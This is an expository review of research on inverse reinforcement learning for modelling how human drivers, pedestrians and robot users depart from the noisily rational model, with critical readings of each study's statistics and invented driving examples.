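*Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games* (2021) relaxes a different assumption, that all drivers reason about one another in the same way. In recorded forced merges, a model that inferred each driver's level of reasoning reproduced the test interactions significantly better than two IRL models that did not. Because those two models assumed that all drivers reason alike, their learned weights were biased towards safety and comfort for both cars.

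### Cut-ins in the same German recordings

*Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving* (Song, 2026), the most direct follow-up to the Delft study, uses the same data to predict whether a driver with a tight gap beside her will cut in within three seconds or stay in lane. Its sample, unlike the Delft study's, includes drivers who stayed, who make up 78.5 per cent of it. A model that predicts cut-ins too readily therefore scores worse.

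Song's most accurate model was right 76.4 per cent of the time, slightly less often than a program that always predicts "stay". Accuracy alone is a poor guide, however, because that program would never warn of a cut-in. *Precision* is the share of predicted cut-ins that happen, and *recall* is the share of real cut-ins that the model predicts. The most accurate model had a precision of 51 per cent and a recall of 24 per cent, so in 1,000 situations with 215 cut-ins, it would catch about 52 and raise about 50 false alarms. Another version, with added features that summarise the previous half-second, such as whether an opportunity had lasted, would catch about 105 but raise about 145 false alarms.

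Song presents this as a large improvement on an earlier model with a hand-built reward, which had a precision of 4.4 per cent. That figure is doubtful, because picking situations at random would give 21.5 per cent, and the earlier model's other reported scores (a recall of 39 per cent for cut-ins and 74.3 per cent for stays) imply a precision of about 29 per cent on such data. The learned models may still be better, but their precision is probably not eleven times as high.

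The learned weights also reveal less about drivers than Song suggests. The search could not move any weight beyond 2, and several of the weights that Song interprets, including the one on safety, ended at that limit. Those weights show the direction of a preference but not its strength. In the three versions without a built-in traffic simulation, the value of cutting in doesn't depend on how the other driver responds, so despite the game-theoretic framework, these versions describe one driver making a noisy choice between two options.

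Song attributes much of the remaining error to factors cameras can't record, such as distraction, mood and tolerance for risk. Two drivers in nearly identical traffic can make different choices, which limits how accurately any model can predict them from positions and speeds alone. Even so, the results are more useful to a planner than the Delft agents' behaviour, because they come from held-out data and include false alarms as well as misses.

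### Recent checks on pedestrian models

Researchers have also compared pedestrian models with recorded behaviour, although some recent work described as IRL does not infer pedestrians' motives. Sukup, Bighashdel and Jancura (2026), in *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use eight observed steps of a pedestrian's path to predict the next twelve. An ordinary neural network missed the final position by 1.18 metres on average across five standard sets of recordings, and they report that their new training methods improved on it in every set. But they define the reward as closeness to the recorded path. The result is a black-box model trained in a different way, and its accuracy is not evidence that pedestrians maximise a learned reward.

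Distance errors are also a poor measure of who gives way to whom. *Realistic pedestrian-driver interaction modelling using multi-agent RL with human perceptual-motor constraints* (2025) adds comparisons of speeds, distances and the order of crossing. Its simulated people learn by trial and error rather than by IRL, under limits on human perception and movement. One version could reproduce both encounters in which the vehicle went first and those in which the pedestrian did. However, its drivers were often more assertive than real ones when they went first, and when they yielded they braked more abruptly and further from the pedestrian. Like the German agents that changed lane, they could choose the right manoeuvre but carry it out differently from people.

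*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) tests whether a simulated pedestrian in front of moving vehicles shows ten crossing behaviours that earlier studies documented in people. One test distinguishes people who cross in a single movement from those who stop or step back partway. Where the earlier studies provide figures, the researchers also compare how often or how strongly each behaviour appears. These tests can reveal a missing behaviour that an average error would hide, but only if someone has already observed that behaviour in people.

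## How real people depart from the model

Recordings of traffic can show that a driver did something the model did not predict, but rarely why. Laboratory tasks can help, because the researchers set the reward. If a participant earns points for landing a simulated spacecraft and keeps crashing it, she probably doesn't want to crash, so the researchers can look for an explanation in her beliefs, her abilities or her attitude to risk. The approach depends on participants caring about the reward and little else.

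### False beliefs about what an action will do

The ideal user knows the physics of the task, so she knows exactly where her car will stop when she brakes. Real people's intuitions about physics are less exact. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of skidding on an icy road and hitting a tennis ball into the net, and cites a classic finding that people tend to ignore or underestimate inertia.

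Suppose a driver believes that her car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, but it brakes at only 5. To stop at a line from 20 metres per second, she starts braking 25 metres before it and ends up 15 metres past it. If IRL assumes that she knows the car's true braking rate, it can only infer that she prefers to stop 15 metres past the line. It then predicts the same overshoot from 10 metres per second, when she would actually overshoot by less than 4 metres.

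To allow for such beliefs, Reddy and her co-authors separate what a person wants from what she expects to happen. Leaving out a factor that discounts later rewards, their model is

P(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) )

Q(s, a) = average of R(s, a, s′) + V(s′), with s′ drawn from T(s′ | s, a)

Q is the total reward the person expects if she takes action a in state s and continues sensibly afterwards. R is the immediate reward, V is the value of the next state s′, and T gives the probability of each next state. Standard IRL sets T to the real physics and searches for R. Reddy and colleagues instead record people on tasks where R is known, and search for the T that makes their actions most probable. They can use this T to infer what the same people want in other tasks.

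A single task isn't enough to identify T. If the researchers watch someone steer towards only one target, they can explain everything she does by a belief that every action leads straight to that target. Recording several tasks with different targets rules out this explanation. The researchers also tried limiting T to outcomes that some action could really produce, which helped when a simulated user's false beliefs were the same everywhere.

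In one simulation, the users had mixed up what their buttons did. Standard IRL learned the wrong rewards from their behaviour, but learned accurate ones once it used estimates of what the users believed their buttons did. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did much worse. Reddy and colleagues connect this result to Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that a person's aims cannot be distinguished from her errors by behaviour alone.

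Twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. They crashed often, and the physics that best explained their play was slower than the game's real physics, as if they underestimated gravity. The researchers used this estimate to help the players. When a player pressed a button, the program worked out where that action would have taken the craft under the slower physics, then chose the action that would take it there in the real game.

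Each participant played 45 rounds with help and 45 without. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often (p < .0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. The program that helped each player had learned from the unassisted play of earlier participants, so players probably shared the same error.

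It is less certain that the error was a false belief. A player who expects the craft to fall slowly will fire the engine too late, but so will a player with slow reactions. Unassisted players performed only 18 actions a minute, compared with 84 with help. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may know the real physics but plan with a simplified version because the full one is too demanding. The help could work in all these cases, but predictions of later behaviour would differ, because practice may correct a false belief more readily than a slow reaction.

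### Options the person did not have

The noisily rational model compares what a person did with everything she could have done instead. In practice, researchers usually include every trajectory the machine can physically carry out, although the person may be unable to produce most of them. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) calls the trajectories she can produce her *choice set*. In the paper's example, a person uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee upright. Because she has limited control of the arm, the best she can do is keep the cup from tipping over completely.

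Suppose a person giving a robot a demonstration spills 75 per cent of the coffee in a cup. The robot considers two equally likely rewards: −4 times the share spilled, if she wants the cup upright, and +4 times that share, if she wants to spill the coffee. If the robot assumes that she could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, it becomes 88 per cent sure that she wanted to spill the coffee. If it assumes that she could only have spilled 75 or 100 per cent, the same demonstration and candidate rewards make it 73 per cent sure that she wanted the cup upright.

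The robot will never know a person's choice set exactly, and Jonnavittula and Losey argue that underestimating it is safer than overestimating it. They prove that, for a person who always picks the best available option, a robot that overestimates the choice set can become certain of the wrong reward. The worst case for a robot that underestimates the set is that it learns nothing.

Waiting for people to reveal their choice set doesn't work well, because they are trying to demonstrate good behaviour rather than everything they can do. In one of Jonnavittula and Losey's calculations, a fairly consistent user can either tilt the cup or flip it over. The chance that she flips it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

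Their robot instead generates alternatives from the demonstration. It adds small random deviations and looks for similar movements that need fewer joystick commands or fewer changes of command. Since most people could have produced these simpler movements, the robot assumes that the person had a reason for the extra effort.

Ten students tested the method by controlling a seven-joint arm with a two-axis joystick. In each of three tasks, the set-up prevented them from demonstrating what they wanted. For example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. The method estimated the intended reward more accurately than a learner that considered every possible trajectory, and its movements came closer to the intended ones. It also did better than a learner that considered only random deviations, and participants rated it higher than both learners.

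These tasks suited the method because the researchers had created the limitations and knew what participants were trying to do. In other settings, a person may choose a moderate outcome on purpose. For example, a driver may leave a medium gap even though she could leave a larger one. A robot that compares her only with clumsier drivers may infer that she wants as much space as possible.

Even if the robot knew a driver's real aim, that would not be enough to predict her driving. If she wants to move over but hasn't noticed the free lane beside her, the robot must leave that lane out of her options when it predicts what she will do.

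### Options that are nearly the same

Even if every option is available to the person, the way a model counts options can distort its predictions. If someone can walk around an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both routes are equally good, the noisily rational model gives each a probability of 50 per cent. Adding two more routes on the right that barely differ from the first changes the probability of each route to 25 per cent, halving the predicted probability of going left.

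Driving models that sample trajectories can have the same problem. If researchers generate twenty slightly different ways of staying in lane and five ways of changing lane, the model will favour staying in lane partly because it has more samples of it.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, correct for this by dividing each trajectory's weight by a measure of how many similar ones there are:

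p(ξ) ∝ exp( R(ξ) ) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

ξ is a trajectory, and the sum runs over all trajectories ξ′, including ξ itself. The similarity s is largest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features move apart. If the three routes on the right count as identical, LESS divides the weight of each by three, and the probability of going left returns to 50 per cent. LESS stands for "Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections".

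The researchers asked people online to choose a route across a grid. When the grid had one good route on each side of an obstacle, 47.5 per cent of 40 people went left. Another 37 people saw the same grid with two extra routes on the right. From the first group's choices, the noisily rational model predicted that 23 per cent of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5 per cent. In fact, 41 per cent went left.

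Bobu and colleagues report that this differs significantly from the noisily rational prediction but not from the LESS prediction. However, they treated the first group's 47.5 per cent as exact in their test, although it comes from only 40 people. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value for the noisily rational prediction to about .08. The result still favours LESS, but settling the question would require a larger study.

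Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people guide a robot arm as it carried a coffee mug, in one task keeping it away from a laptop. They didn't know each person's true reward, so they measured consistency instead of accuracy. The robot inferred the reward ten times from the same demonstration, each time with a different random sample of alternative trajectories. In the laptop task, LESS was more consistent than the noisily rational model with samples of up to 100 trajectories, but not with 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, LESS was less consistent than the noisily rational model. They say they don't know whether it was also less accurate.

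### Choices under risk

An ideal user who is unsure what will happen multiplies each possible reward by its probability and picks the action with the highest total. People often choose differently. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) give the example of a choice between a certain $100 and an 80 per cent chance of $130. The gamble is worth $104 on average, yet people tend to take the certain $100.

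In the noisily rational model, more noise means more random mistakes, which bring the probabilities of two actions closer to 50 per cent but never make the action with the lower average reward the more likely one. If most people prefer a certain $100 to a gamble with a higher average reward, the model is misspecified, because no level of noise fits their choices.

Kwon and her co-authors replace average reward with *cumulative prospect theory*, a version of prospect theory in which people distort both rewards and probabilities. The distorted reward is

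v(R) = R^α for gains, and −λ(−R)^α′ for losses

An exponent below 1 makes the difference between large rewards count for less than the same difference between small ones. A λ above 1 makes losses count for more than gains. The distorted probability of a gain is

w(p) = p^γ / ( p^γ + (1 − p)^γ )^(1/γ)

With γ below 1, small probabilities generally count for more than they should and large ones for less. Losses use the same formula with their own exponent. For an action with several possible outcomes, the model orders the outcomes by reward, applies w to cumulative probabilities, and adds up the weighted rewards to get R_CPT. The person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βR_CPT), where β again measures consistency.

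With the illustrative values α = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, the certain $100 is worth 100^0.8, or 39.8. The $130 is worth 49.1, but its 80 per cent probability counts as only 60 per cent, so the gamble is worth 29.4. The certain $100 now has the higher value in the model.

Kwon and colleagues asked 30 people online to imagine approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would mean a $500 ticket, while stopping would mean a fine for returning the car late. Stopping was the better choice in versions where the light would turn red 95 per cent of the time, and accelerating was better where it would turn red 5 per cent of the time. Most people stopped in both cases, whether or not they had a time limit.

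Both models predicted these choices about equally well when stopping was the better option, but prospect theory predicted them significantly better when it wasn't. In separate questions where one option was much better than the other, people chose the better option 93 per cent of the time. Attitudes to risk therefore seem to matter most when the options are close in average reward.

Other motives could explain the same answers. People who imagine running a red light may think of a crash or of breaking the law as well as the $500. If so, stopping may have been the best choice by their own standards, and the distorted probabilities inferred with prospect theory would come from a feature missing from the model.

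The researchers also had people build a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80 per cent of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. In an online survey of 50 people, a large majority chose the stable tower. Kwon and her co-authors fitted each model to these choices and measured how well it reproduced those same choices. With only two options, a model has just one proportion to match, which is easy with several adjustable parameters. Prospect theory's better fit is therefore weak evidence for its particular formulas.

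The laboratory version tested whether the better prediction was useful. After ten practice rounds, ten people built the tower once with each of two robots. The noisily rational model predicted that they would build the unstable tower, but in 75 per cent of trials they built the stable one, so the robot using that model often reached for a cup they wanted. With the risk-aware robot, people finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance (p < .05 for both).

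A robot that expected everyone to build the stable tower would probably have had the same advantage. The experiment does show that a wrong prediction about a choice worth one point on average can disrupt a shared task. To find out whether prospect theory itself helps, researchers would need to change the points and probabilities and test whether a model fitted to the old choices predicts the new ones.

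### Mistakes that one person repeats

In many noisily rational models, each action is a separate random draw, so a driver who has just made a poor choice is no more likely than anyone else to make another. People's mistakes are often more persistent. A driver who misjudges speeds today will probably misjudge them tomorrow.

If drivers yield to a merging car 80 per cent of the time, every driver may yield four times in five, or four drivers in five may always yield and the fifth never. The two cases look the same if the robot meets each driver only once. If it meets the same driver three times, the probability that she yields every time is 51 per cent in the first case and 80 per cent in the second. Once she has refused, the probability that she yields next time is still 80 per cent in the first case but zero in the second.

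Treating a driver's errors as independent can also make a robot overconfident within a single merge. Suppose the model gives a driver a 50 per cent chance of starting to brake in each tenth of a second. It then predicts only a 0.1 per cent chance that she still hasn't braked after one second. If half of all drivers brake at once and the other half aren't looking, the true chance is 50 per cent.

One remedy is to treat the person's way of making choices as lasting and infer it from her behaviour. *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2019) does this for people who teach a robot. After each of the teacher's actions, the robot updates its joint belief about what she wants to convey and how she teaches, much as the probing car updates its belief about a driver's attention.

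In one example, a person teaches a robot which screws count as short by pointing to one short screw in each round. Some people point to a short screw close to the length limit, while others pick any short screw. If the robot knows that the person picks screws near the limit, it can infer the limit quickly, but the same inference will be wrong if the person picks at random.

In simulations, the robot that learned each person's strategy sorted more screws correctly than robots that assumed one strategy for everyone. It still did better over time when 90 per cent of users had the same strategy and the robot initially assumed that the two strategies were equally likely. But the simulated users were ideal, and each followed one of two strategies the robot already knew. Losey and O'Malley also assume that a person's strategy stays constant and that the robot doesn't influence it.

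Using separate reward weights for each driver improved predictions on US Highway 101. This suggests that real drivers differ from one another, but a single drive from each is too little data to tell whether those differences last.

### Behaviour meant to teach

Someone who knows that an observer is learning from her may act partly to teach it, rather than only to pursue her own reward. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a person who shows a robot whether it may walk on the grass. If grass and pavement are equally good, a *literal* person might take either, while a *pedagogic* person, who wants to teach, walks on the grass to show that it is allowed.

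A pedagogic robot uses this to learn more. If the person stays on the pavement, it concludes that the grass is probably forbidden, because she would otherwise have walked on it. If she is literal, that conclusion is too strong. A literal robot learns too little from a pedagogic person's choice.

Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. A pedagogic person tries to teach the robot, a literal person doesn't, and each robot is named for the kind of person it expects. The proof assumes that each robot responds in the best way to the person it expects, and that a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. A literal robot therefore does no better with a literal person than with a pedagogic one, and a pedagogic robot does no better with a literal person than a literal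 robot does.

They tested this on data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that another person would learn from their route, and they also earned money for that person's points. People in this teaching group tended to visit more of the safe colours and sometimes walked over safe tiles repeatedly.

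In Milli and Dragan's model, a pedagogic person gets a bonus, on top of her usual reward, for each step that raises a literal observer's belief in the correct reward. They compared a literal robot, which assumes the person is not teaching, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes she is, by measuring how often each would have inferred the correct reward from people's recorded routes. As their proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. Even with people who were teaching, the pedagogic robot did slightly worse than the literal robot, but the difference was not significant.

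This is partly because people varied. The pedagogic model better described only 70 per cent of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points and the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to explain the results with real people, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too. These participants were also teaching another person, and people may teach a robot differently.

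A model that combined literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's routes much better, but the pedagogic robot's inferences didn't improve when it used this model. Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen with a numerical example, adapted here to drivers. Suppose there are three attentive drivers, of whom two brake and one eases off, and six distracted drivers, of whom two ease off and four hold their speed. Model A predicts exactly these frequencies. Model B wrongly predicts that distracted drivers ease off two times in three, so it makes the observed behaviour only a quarter as probable as model A does.

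Suppose a robot that considers both types equally likely sees a driver ease off. Using model A, it estimates a 50 per cent chance that she is distracted. Using model B, it estimates 67 per cent, which matches the data, because two of the three drivers who eased off were distracted. Model B's error happens to offset the robot's false assumption that the two types are equally common. With the right starting proportions, model A would also have given 67 per cent. A better model of behaviour can therefore lead to worse inferences if another part of the robot's reasoning is wrong.

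### Changing expectations of the robot

People can also change their behaviour as they get to know the robot. Someone who meets a mobile robot for the first time may keep well away from it, then walk closer once they have seen it avoid people. An ideal user, who has a fixed reward and already knows the robot's full plan, would not change in this way.

*AToM* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) models this change directly. The name stands for adaptive theory of mind, and theory of mind is the ability to infer what others think and intend. In the model, the person imagines how she and the robot will move, based on a top speed and a preferred distance that she attributes to each of them. The program treats this imagined situation as a game and finds a Nash equilibrium, which predicts how she will move and how she expects the robot to move. It then compares both predictions with what happened and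 adjusts the speeds and distances. The model drops the assumption that the person knows the robot's plan, but the researchers chose the form of its cost function by hand instead of learning it by IRL.

Liao and colleagues first tested the model on simulated people who changed over repeated meetings, for example by walking faster and keeping less distance. The model predicted their behaviour more accurately than four other methods, including two neural networks, and was the only one whose errors shrank from round to round. In a doorway scenario, a robot that used a standard formula for pedestrian movement collided with the simulated person in 7 of 15 rounds. These tests favoured the new model because the simulated people mostly changed in speed and distance, the two quantities it adjusts.

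Ten people who had never interacted with the robot shared a real doorway with it for 20 rounds each. One participant always went first after round 5. Another went first in rounds 6 to 11 but gave way after round 15. The robot reached its goal faster during periods when a participant behaved consistently, and there were no collisions.

Liao and colleagues report no results for any other prediction method with the real participants, so it is unclear how much the model contributed. The participants may have learned to work around the robot, and any method that learns from recent behaviour should do better with someone who always goes first. The study does provide evidence that people's responses to the same robot can change within 20 meetings, and not all in the same direction.

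### What richer models cost

Each of these corrections adds something that researchers have to measure or choose. The noisily rational model needs one number for consistency in addition to the reward, and prospect theory needs five more. Reddy and colleagues used at most seven parameters for people's beliefs about physics in their continuous tasks, and say that using more would require better ways to rule out implausible answers. LESS needs a measure of similarity, and Jonnavittula and Losey's method needs settings that may depend on the task.

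Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot with too little data could overfit, meaning it fits accidental details of the recorded choices and predicts new ones badly. This is a particular concern with short traffic recordings.

A model with more parameters can also explain the same behaviour in more ways. The table gives the values prospect theory assigns to the tower and money choices under two invented settings.

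| Setting | Stable tower | Unstable tower | Certain $100 | 80% chance of $130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.8, γ = 0.6 | 11.0 | 10.8 | 39.8 | 29.4 |
| α = 0.95, γ = 1 | 17.2 | 16.6 | 79.4 | 81.5 |

Both settings predict that a person will favour the stable tower, so watching someone keep building it gives the robot little reason to prefer one setting over the other. But the settings predict different choices about the money, so a robot that has only watched someone stack cups can't tell whether that person would take the certain $100.

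The ambiguity grows when several departures are possible at once. Suppose a driver holds her speed as a robot car edges in front of her. She may believe her brakes are stronger than they are, or she may not have noticed that she could change lanes. She may be willing to take the risk, or she may have learned from earlier encounters that this kind of car always backs off. A separate model could account for each explanation, and all of these models could fit one recording equally well.

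Researchers can separate some of these explanations by changing one thing at a time. Practice with the brakes should correct a false belief about stopping distance but leave the driver's attitude to risk largely unchanged. A driver who counts on the robot to back off should become more careful after it fails to once. A driver who hadn't noticed the free lane should move over when someone points it out. A robot in traffic can rarely run such tests, so it may have to plan without knowing which explanation is right.

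## How much a wrong model costs the plan

People's departures from the model make a robot's predictions worse, but a wrong prediction costs the robot reward only if it changes what the robot does. The cost of a wrong model is therefore the difference between two plans, both scored against the person's real behaviour:

loss = R_R(best plan, her real response to it) − R_R(chosen plan, her real response to it)

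The predicted response does not appear in this formula. It matters only because the robot uses it to choose the plan.

Suppose a robot gains 10 points if it merges ahead of a driver who makes room, loses 1,000 if she doesn't, and gains 2 if it waits. Merging is worthwhile only if she makes room more than about 99.2 per cent of the time. If the model's estimate is 50 per cent and the true figure is 90, the error is large but loses no points, because the robot should wait in either case. If the estimate is 99.9 per cent and the true figure is 97, the robot merges, expecting about 9 points, and averages −20.3. An error of less than 3 percentage points then leaves it 22.3 points worse off on average than if it had waited, while merging could have gained it at most 8 points over waiting.

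A wrong model does less harm when the robot can adjust its plan by degrees. In the earlier intrusion example, the loss is half the square of the error in k, so an error of 0.1 reduces the score by only 0.005 points. A merge is riskier because the robot has to end up either ahead of the driver or behind her.

### A merge that depends on the driver making room

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) judged human models by the reward a robot earned using them. Their simulated robot car starts in the middle of three lanes, ahead of a driver who is in the middle or left lane. Further ahead, two trucks block the middle and right lanes. The robot does best if it moves into the left lane ahead of the driver and makes her slow down. If it lets her pass and then merges behind her, it loses a lot of forward progress.

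The driver is a program that is given the robot's plan and plans five steps ahead. It maximises a weighted sum of features for closeness to the robot, lane edges, forward progress, harsh control and leaving the road. The researchers tuned the weights until the driving looked natural.

They compared three kinds of learner. The reward-based learner, which they call "theory of mind", uses IRL to learn the weights on its features. She is an ideal user for this learner because it has the right features and the right account of how she plans. The black-box learner is a neural network that predicts her plan from both cars' recent movements and the robot's plan. The robot can use either learner's predictions to optimise its own plan. The third learner is model-free, so it makes no predictions about her and finds out by trial and error which robot actions work.

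| Learner | Interaction data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-based | Robot driving near her at constant speed | Merged ahead from the start, and improved with data |
| Black-box | The same | Did not learn to merge ahead |
| Black-box | Drives by the robot using its latest predictions | Did not learn to merge ahead |
| Black-box | The same, plus drives by a robot with a perfect model of her | Matched the reward-based learner, with about ten times the data |
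| Model-free | The robot's own trial and error | Earned less, with several orders of magnitude more data |

The reward-based learner was ahead before it had any interaction data. Both it and the network began with recordings of her driving alone, and their predictions were very similar. They differed in how much those predictions changed with the robot's plan, the sensitivity du_H*/du_R that the planner relies on. Because nobody had been near her in the recordings, changing the robot's plan hardly changed the network's output, and the robot planned to wait. The reward function included a penalty for closeness, which implied that she would slow down for a car moving in front of her. The two models led to opposite manoeuvres even though their average prediction errors would have been almost the same.

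The head start was partly due to the set-up. Recordings of someone driving alone don't show how much she minds other cars, so the closeness penalty presumably stayed near its initial weight. Swamy and colleagues say that with a different starting point, and data in which the robot had no influence on her, the reward-based learner would have looked the same as the black-box learners that failed.

Letting the robot collect its own data didn't help the network, because the network's predictions determined what the robot collected. The network predicted that the human driver would not make room, so the robot let her pass. She then had no reason to make room, and the new data matched the prediction. The network learned about merging only when the researchers added drives by a robot that had been given an accurate model of her reactions. A real robot would not have such drives to learn from, but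 the researchers suggest that it might learn from recordings of people interacting with one another, since some of them do make room.

### Eight drivers who break the assumptions

The researchers then altered the simulated driver in eight ways that made the reward-based model misspecified.

| Altered driver | How she differs from the model |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Sees other cars only within a double cone with an angle of 45 degrees |
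| Lane prediction | Does not know the robot's plan, and swerves out of her lane if the robot turns slightly towards it |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Non-isotropic distance | Minds a car in front or behind more than one beside her |
| Bounded controls | Has half the usual limits on acceleration and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in her blind spot |
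| Panicking | Drives slowly, and stops at once if a car is less than two car-lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to get in front of the robot instead of keeping away from it |

When Swamy and colleagues trained both kinds of model on these drivers, the reward-based learner again did better with little data. With more data, the black-box learner matched it in most cases but never beat it. This is surprising, because a flexible network with enough suitable data should predict such drivers better than a model that cannot match them. They found that the network's predictions were not the problem. The robot got more reward when it used the reward-based model's predictions, even though those predictions were still wrong.

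The robot's short planning horizon explains this result. The reward-based model predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down more than she did, so merging ahead of her looked like a good choice. Given how she actually drove, merging was a poor choice over the few steps the robot considered, but a good one over the whole drive because it kept the robot from getting stuck behind her.

In an invented example, a robot that merges ahead of another driver gains 1 point per step for 20 steps but incurs a total penalty of 8 points for closeness because she is slow to brake. If the robot looks five steps ahead and predicts her correctly, it expects 5 − 8 = −3, so it waits and scores 0. If it wrongly predicts that she will brake early and that the penalty will be only 3, it expects 5 − 3 = 2, merges, and ends up with 20 − 8 = 12. With a horizon of 20 steps, the robot would merge under either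 prediction, so the error would no longer help. If the actual penalty were 30, the same error would lead the robot to merge and end up with 20 − 30 = −10.

The benefit also depends on how the researchers scored the robot. They call its merge in front of the aggressive driver aggressive too, and say it was the right decision "at least according to the reward function we specified". With two aggressive cars competing for one gap, the merge might score much worse under a reward function that gave more weight to near misses.

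In another experiment, the researchers trained the models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. The reward-based model generally did better. The myopic, panicking and bounded-controls drivers were slower than the original, which made merging ahead even more advantageous, and the reward-based model kept predicting that this would work. The unfamiliar behaviour made the network's predictions worse. Both models did about as well as before with the lane-prediction and blind-spot-protective drivers, who behaved much like the original.

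None of these tests involved real people. Swamy et al. say that their alterations may not represent how real people differ from the model, and that they tested only one task and one reward-based model. Most of the altered drivers still maximise a reward built from similar features, so they may be easier for that model to predict than real people are. The researchers expect that, with enough data, black-box models would usually outperform the reward-based one.

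They also chose a task in which the driver's reaction matters. In an earlier version that Swamy and colleagues describe, the robot came up behind the driver to make her move over. Nearly any wrong prediction still had her leaving the robot's lane, so the robot chose the right plan anyway, and random predictions were as useful as accurate ones. The study is good evidence that a more accurate predictor can produce a worse plan, but it can't establish which type of model is better for real drivers.

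### What wrong assumptions do to the learned reward

A robot that uses IRL can also go wrong at an earlier stage, because a false assumption about how people choose distorts the reward it learns. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out which false assumptions do no harm. Let f be the assumed rule that turns a reward into behaviour, and g the rule the person really follows. If her true reward is R*, she behaves as g(R*), and IRL finds a reward R_H that would produce the same behaviour under the assumed rule:

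f(R_H) = g(R*)

They call f robust to g if R_H is always equivalent to R*. Under their weaker standard, two rewards are equivalent if the same policies are optimal for both. Under the stricter one, the rewards must also rank all other policies in the same order. The theorems assume finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and behaviour that the assumed rule could produce from some reward.

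| Assumed rule | Errors allowed by the weaker standard | Errors allowed by the stricter standard |
|---|---|---|
| Always chooses a best action | None | None, and even a correct assumption is not enough |
| Noisily rational at each step | Any, provided that she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on randomness |

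A person who follows the maximum causal entropy rule maximises her reward plus a bonus for keeping her actions random. The noisily rational formula in the 2016 driving work is closer to this rule than to the step-by-step rule, because it assigns probabilities to whole sequences of actions. The generous entry in the middle row therefore does not straightforwardly apply to the cars in that work.

As in the earlier example of the slow merge, a reward that reproduces a driver's behaviour exactly can still make the robot predict wrongly in a new situation. Suppose that when a robot cuts in, a driver brakes 60 per cent of the time, swerves 30 per cent and holds her speed 10 per cent, and that she swerves only because the robot startles her. The learned reward correctly ranks braking first, so it passes the weaker test, but it also ranks swerving above holding her speed. If the robot later approaches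 too gently to startle her, and a car close behind her rules out braking, the model predicts that she will swerve when she would actually hold her speed.

Skalse and Abate show that if the consequences of the person's actions change, none of the three rules guarantees that the learned reward still gives the right optimal behaviour, even when the assumed rule is correct. A robot that moves into a gap changes what happens to a driver who keeps going, so its predictions rely on the learned reward transferring to the new consequences, which the theorems don't guarantee.

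Another of their theorems concerns the *discount factor* γ, which multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. Suppose a driver loses 3 points by moving into a slower lane to get past a truck three steps later, which is worth 4 points to her. With γ = 0.95, the later gain is worth 3.4 points to her now, so she moves. If the robot assumes γ = 0.8, it can explain the move only if she values the gain at 5.9 points or more. It will then expect her to give up as many as 5.9 points to pass a truck immediately, when she would give up no more than 4.

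Under the theorem, a wrong γ or a wrong account of what actions lead to removes the guarantee for any rule that ignores certain reward changes that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. The standard rules ignore these changes. In driving models, the planning horizon plays a similar role to γ, although the theorem does not deal with it directly. Skalse and Abate note that they require exact equivalence, and that a slightly wrong γ will presumably produce similar optimal behaviour. But in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

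### Small errors in the human model

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion but begin with a similar warning. They measure the error in a human model by its *KL divergence* from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the two assign the same probabilities to every action. They prove that for any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings, there could be a person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, in every state and for every reward, but for whom IRL infers reward parameters with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are also the ones this person is most likely to take, so the result doesn't depend on an unlucky sample.

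To construct such a person, Hong and her co-authors raise the probability of the recorded actions in extremely narrow bands. For instance, the person might be much more likely to accelerate at 1.2000 metres per second squared than at 1.2010, but only if they have one particular reward. All the recordings fall inside these bands, which are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence. The researchers consider this unlikely in practice, and it is hard to think of a driver who behaves like that.

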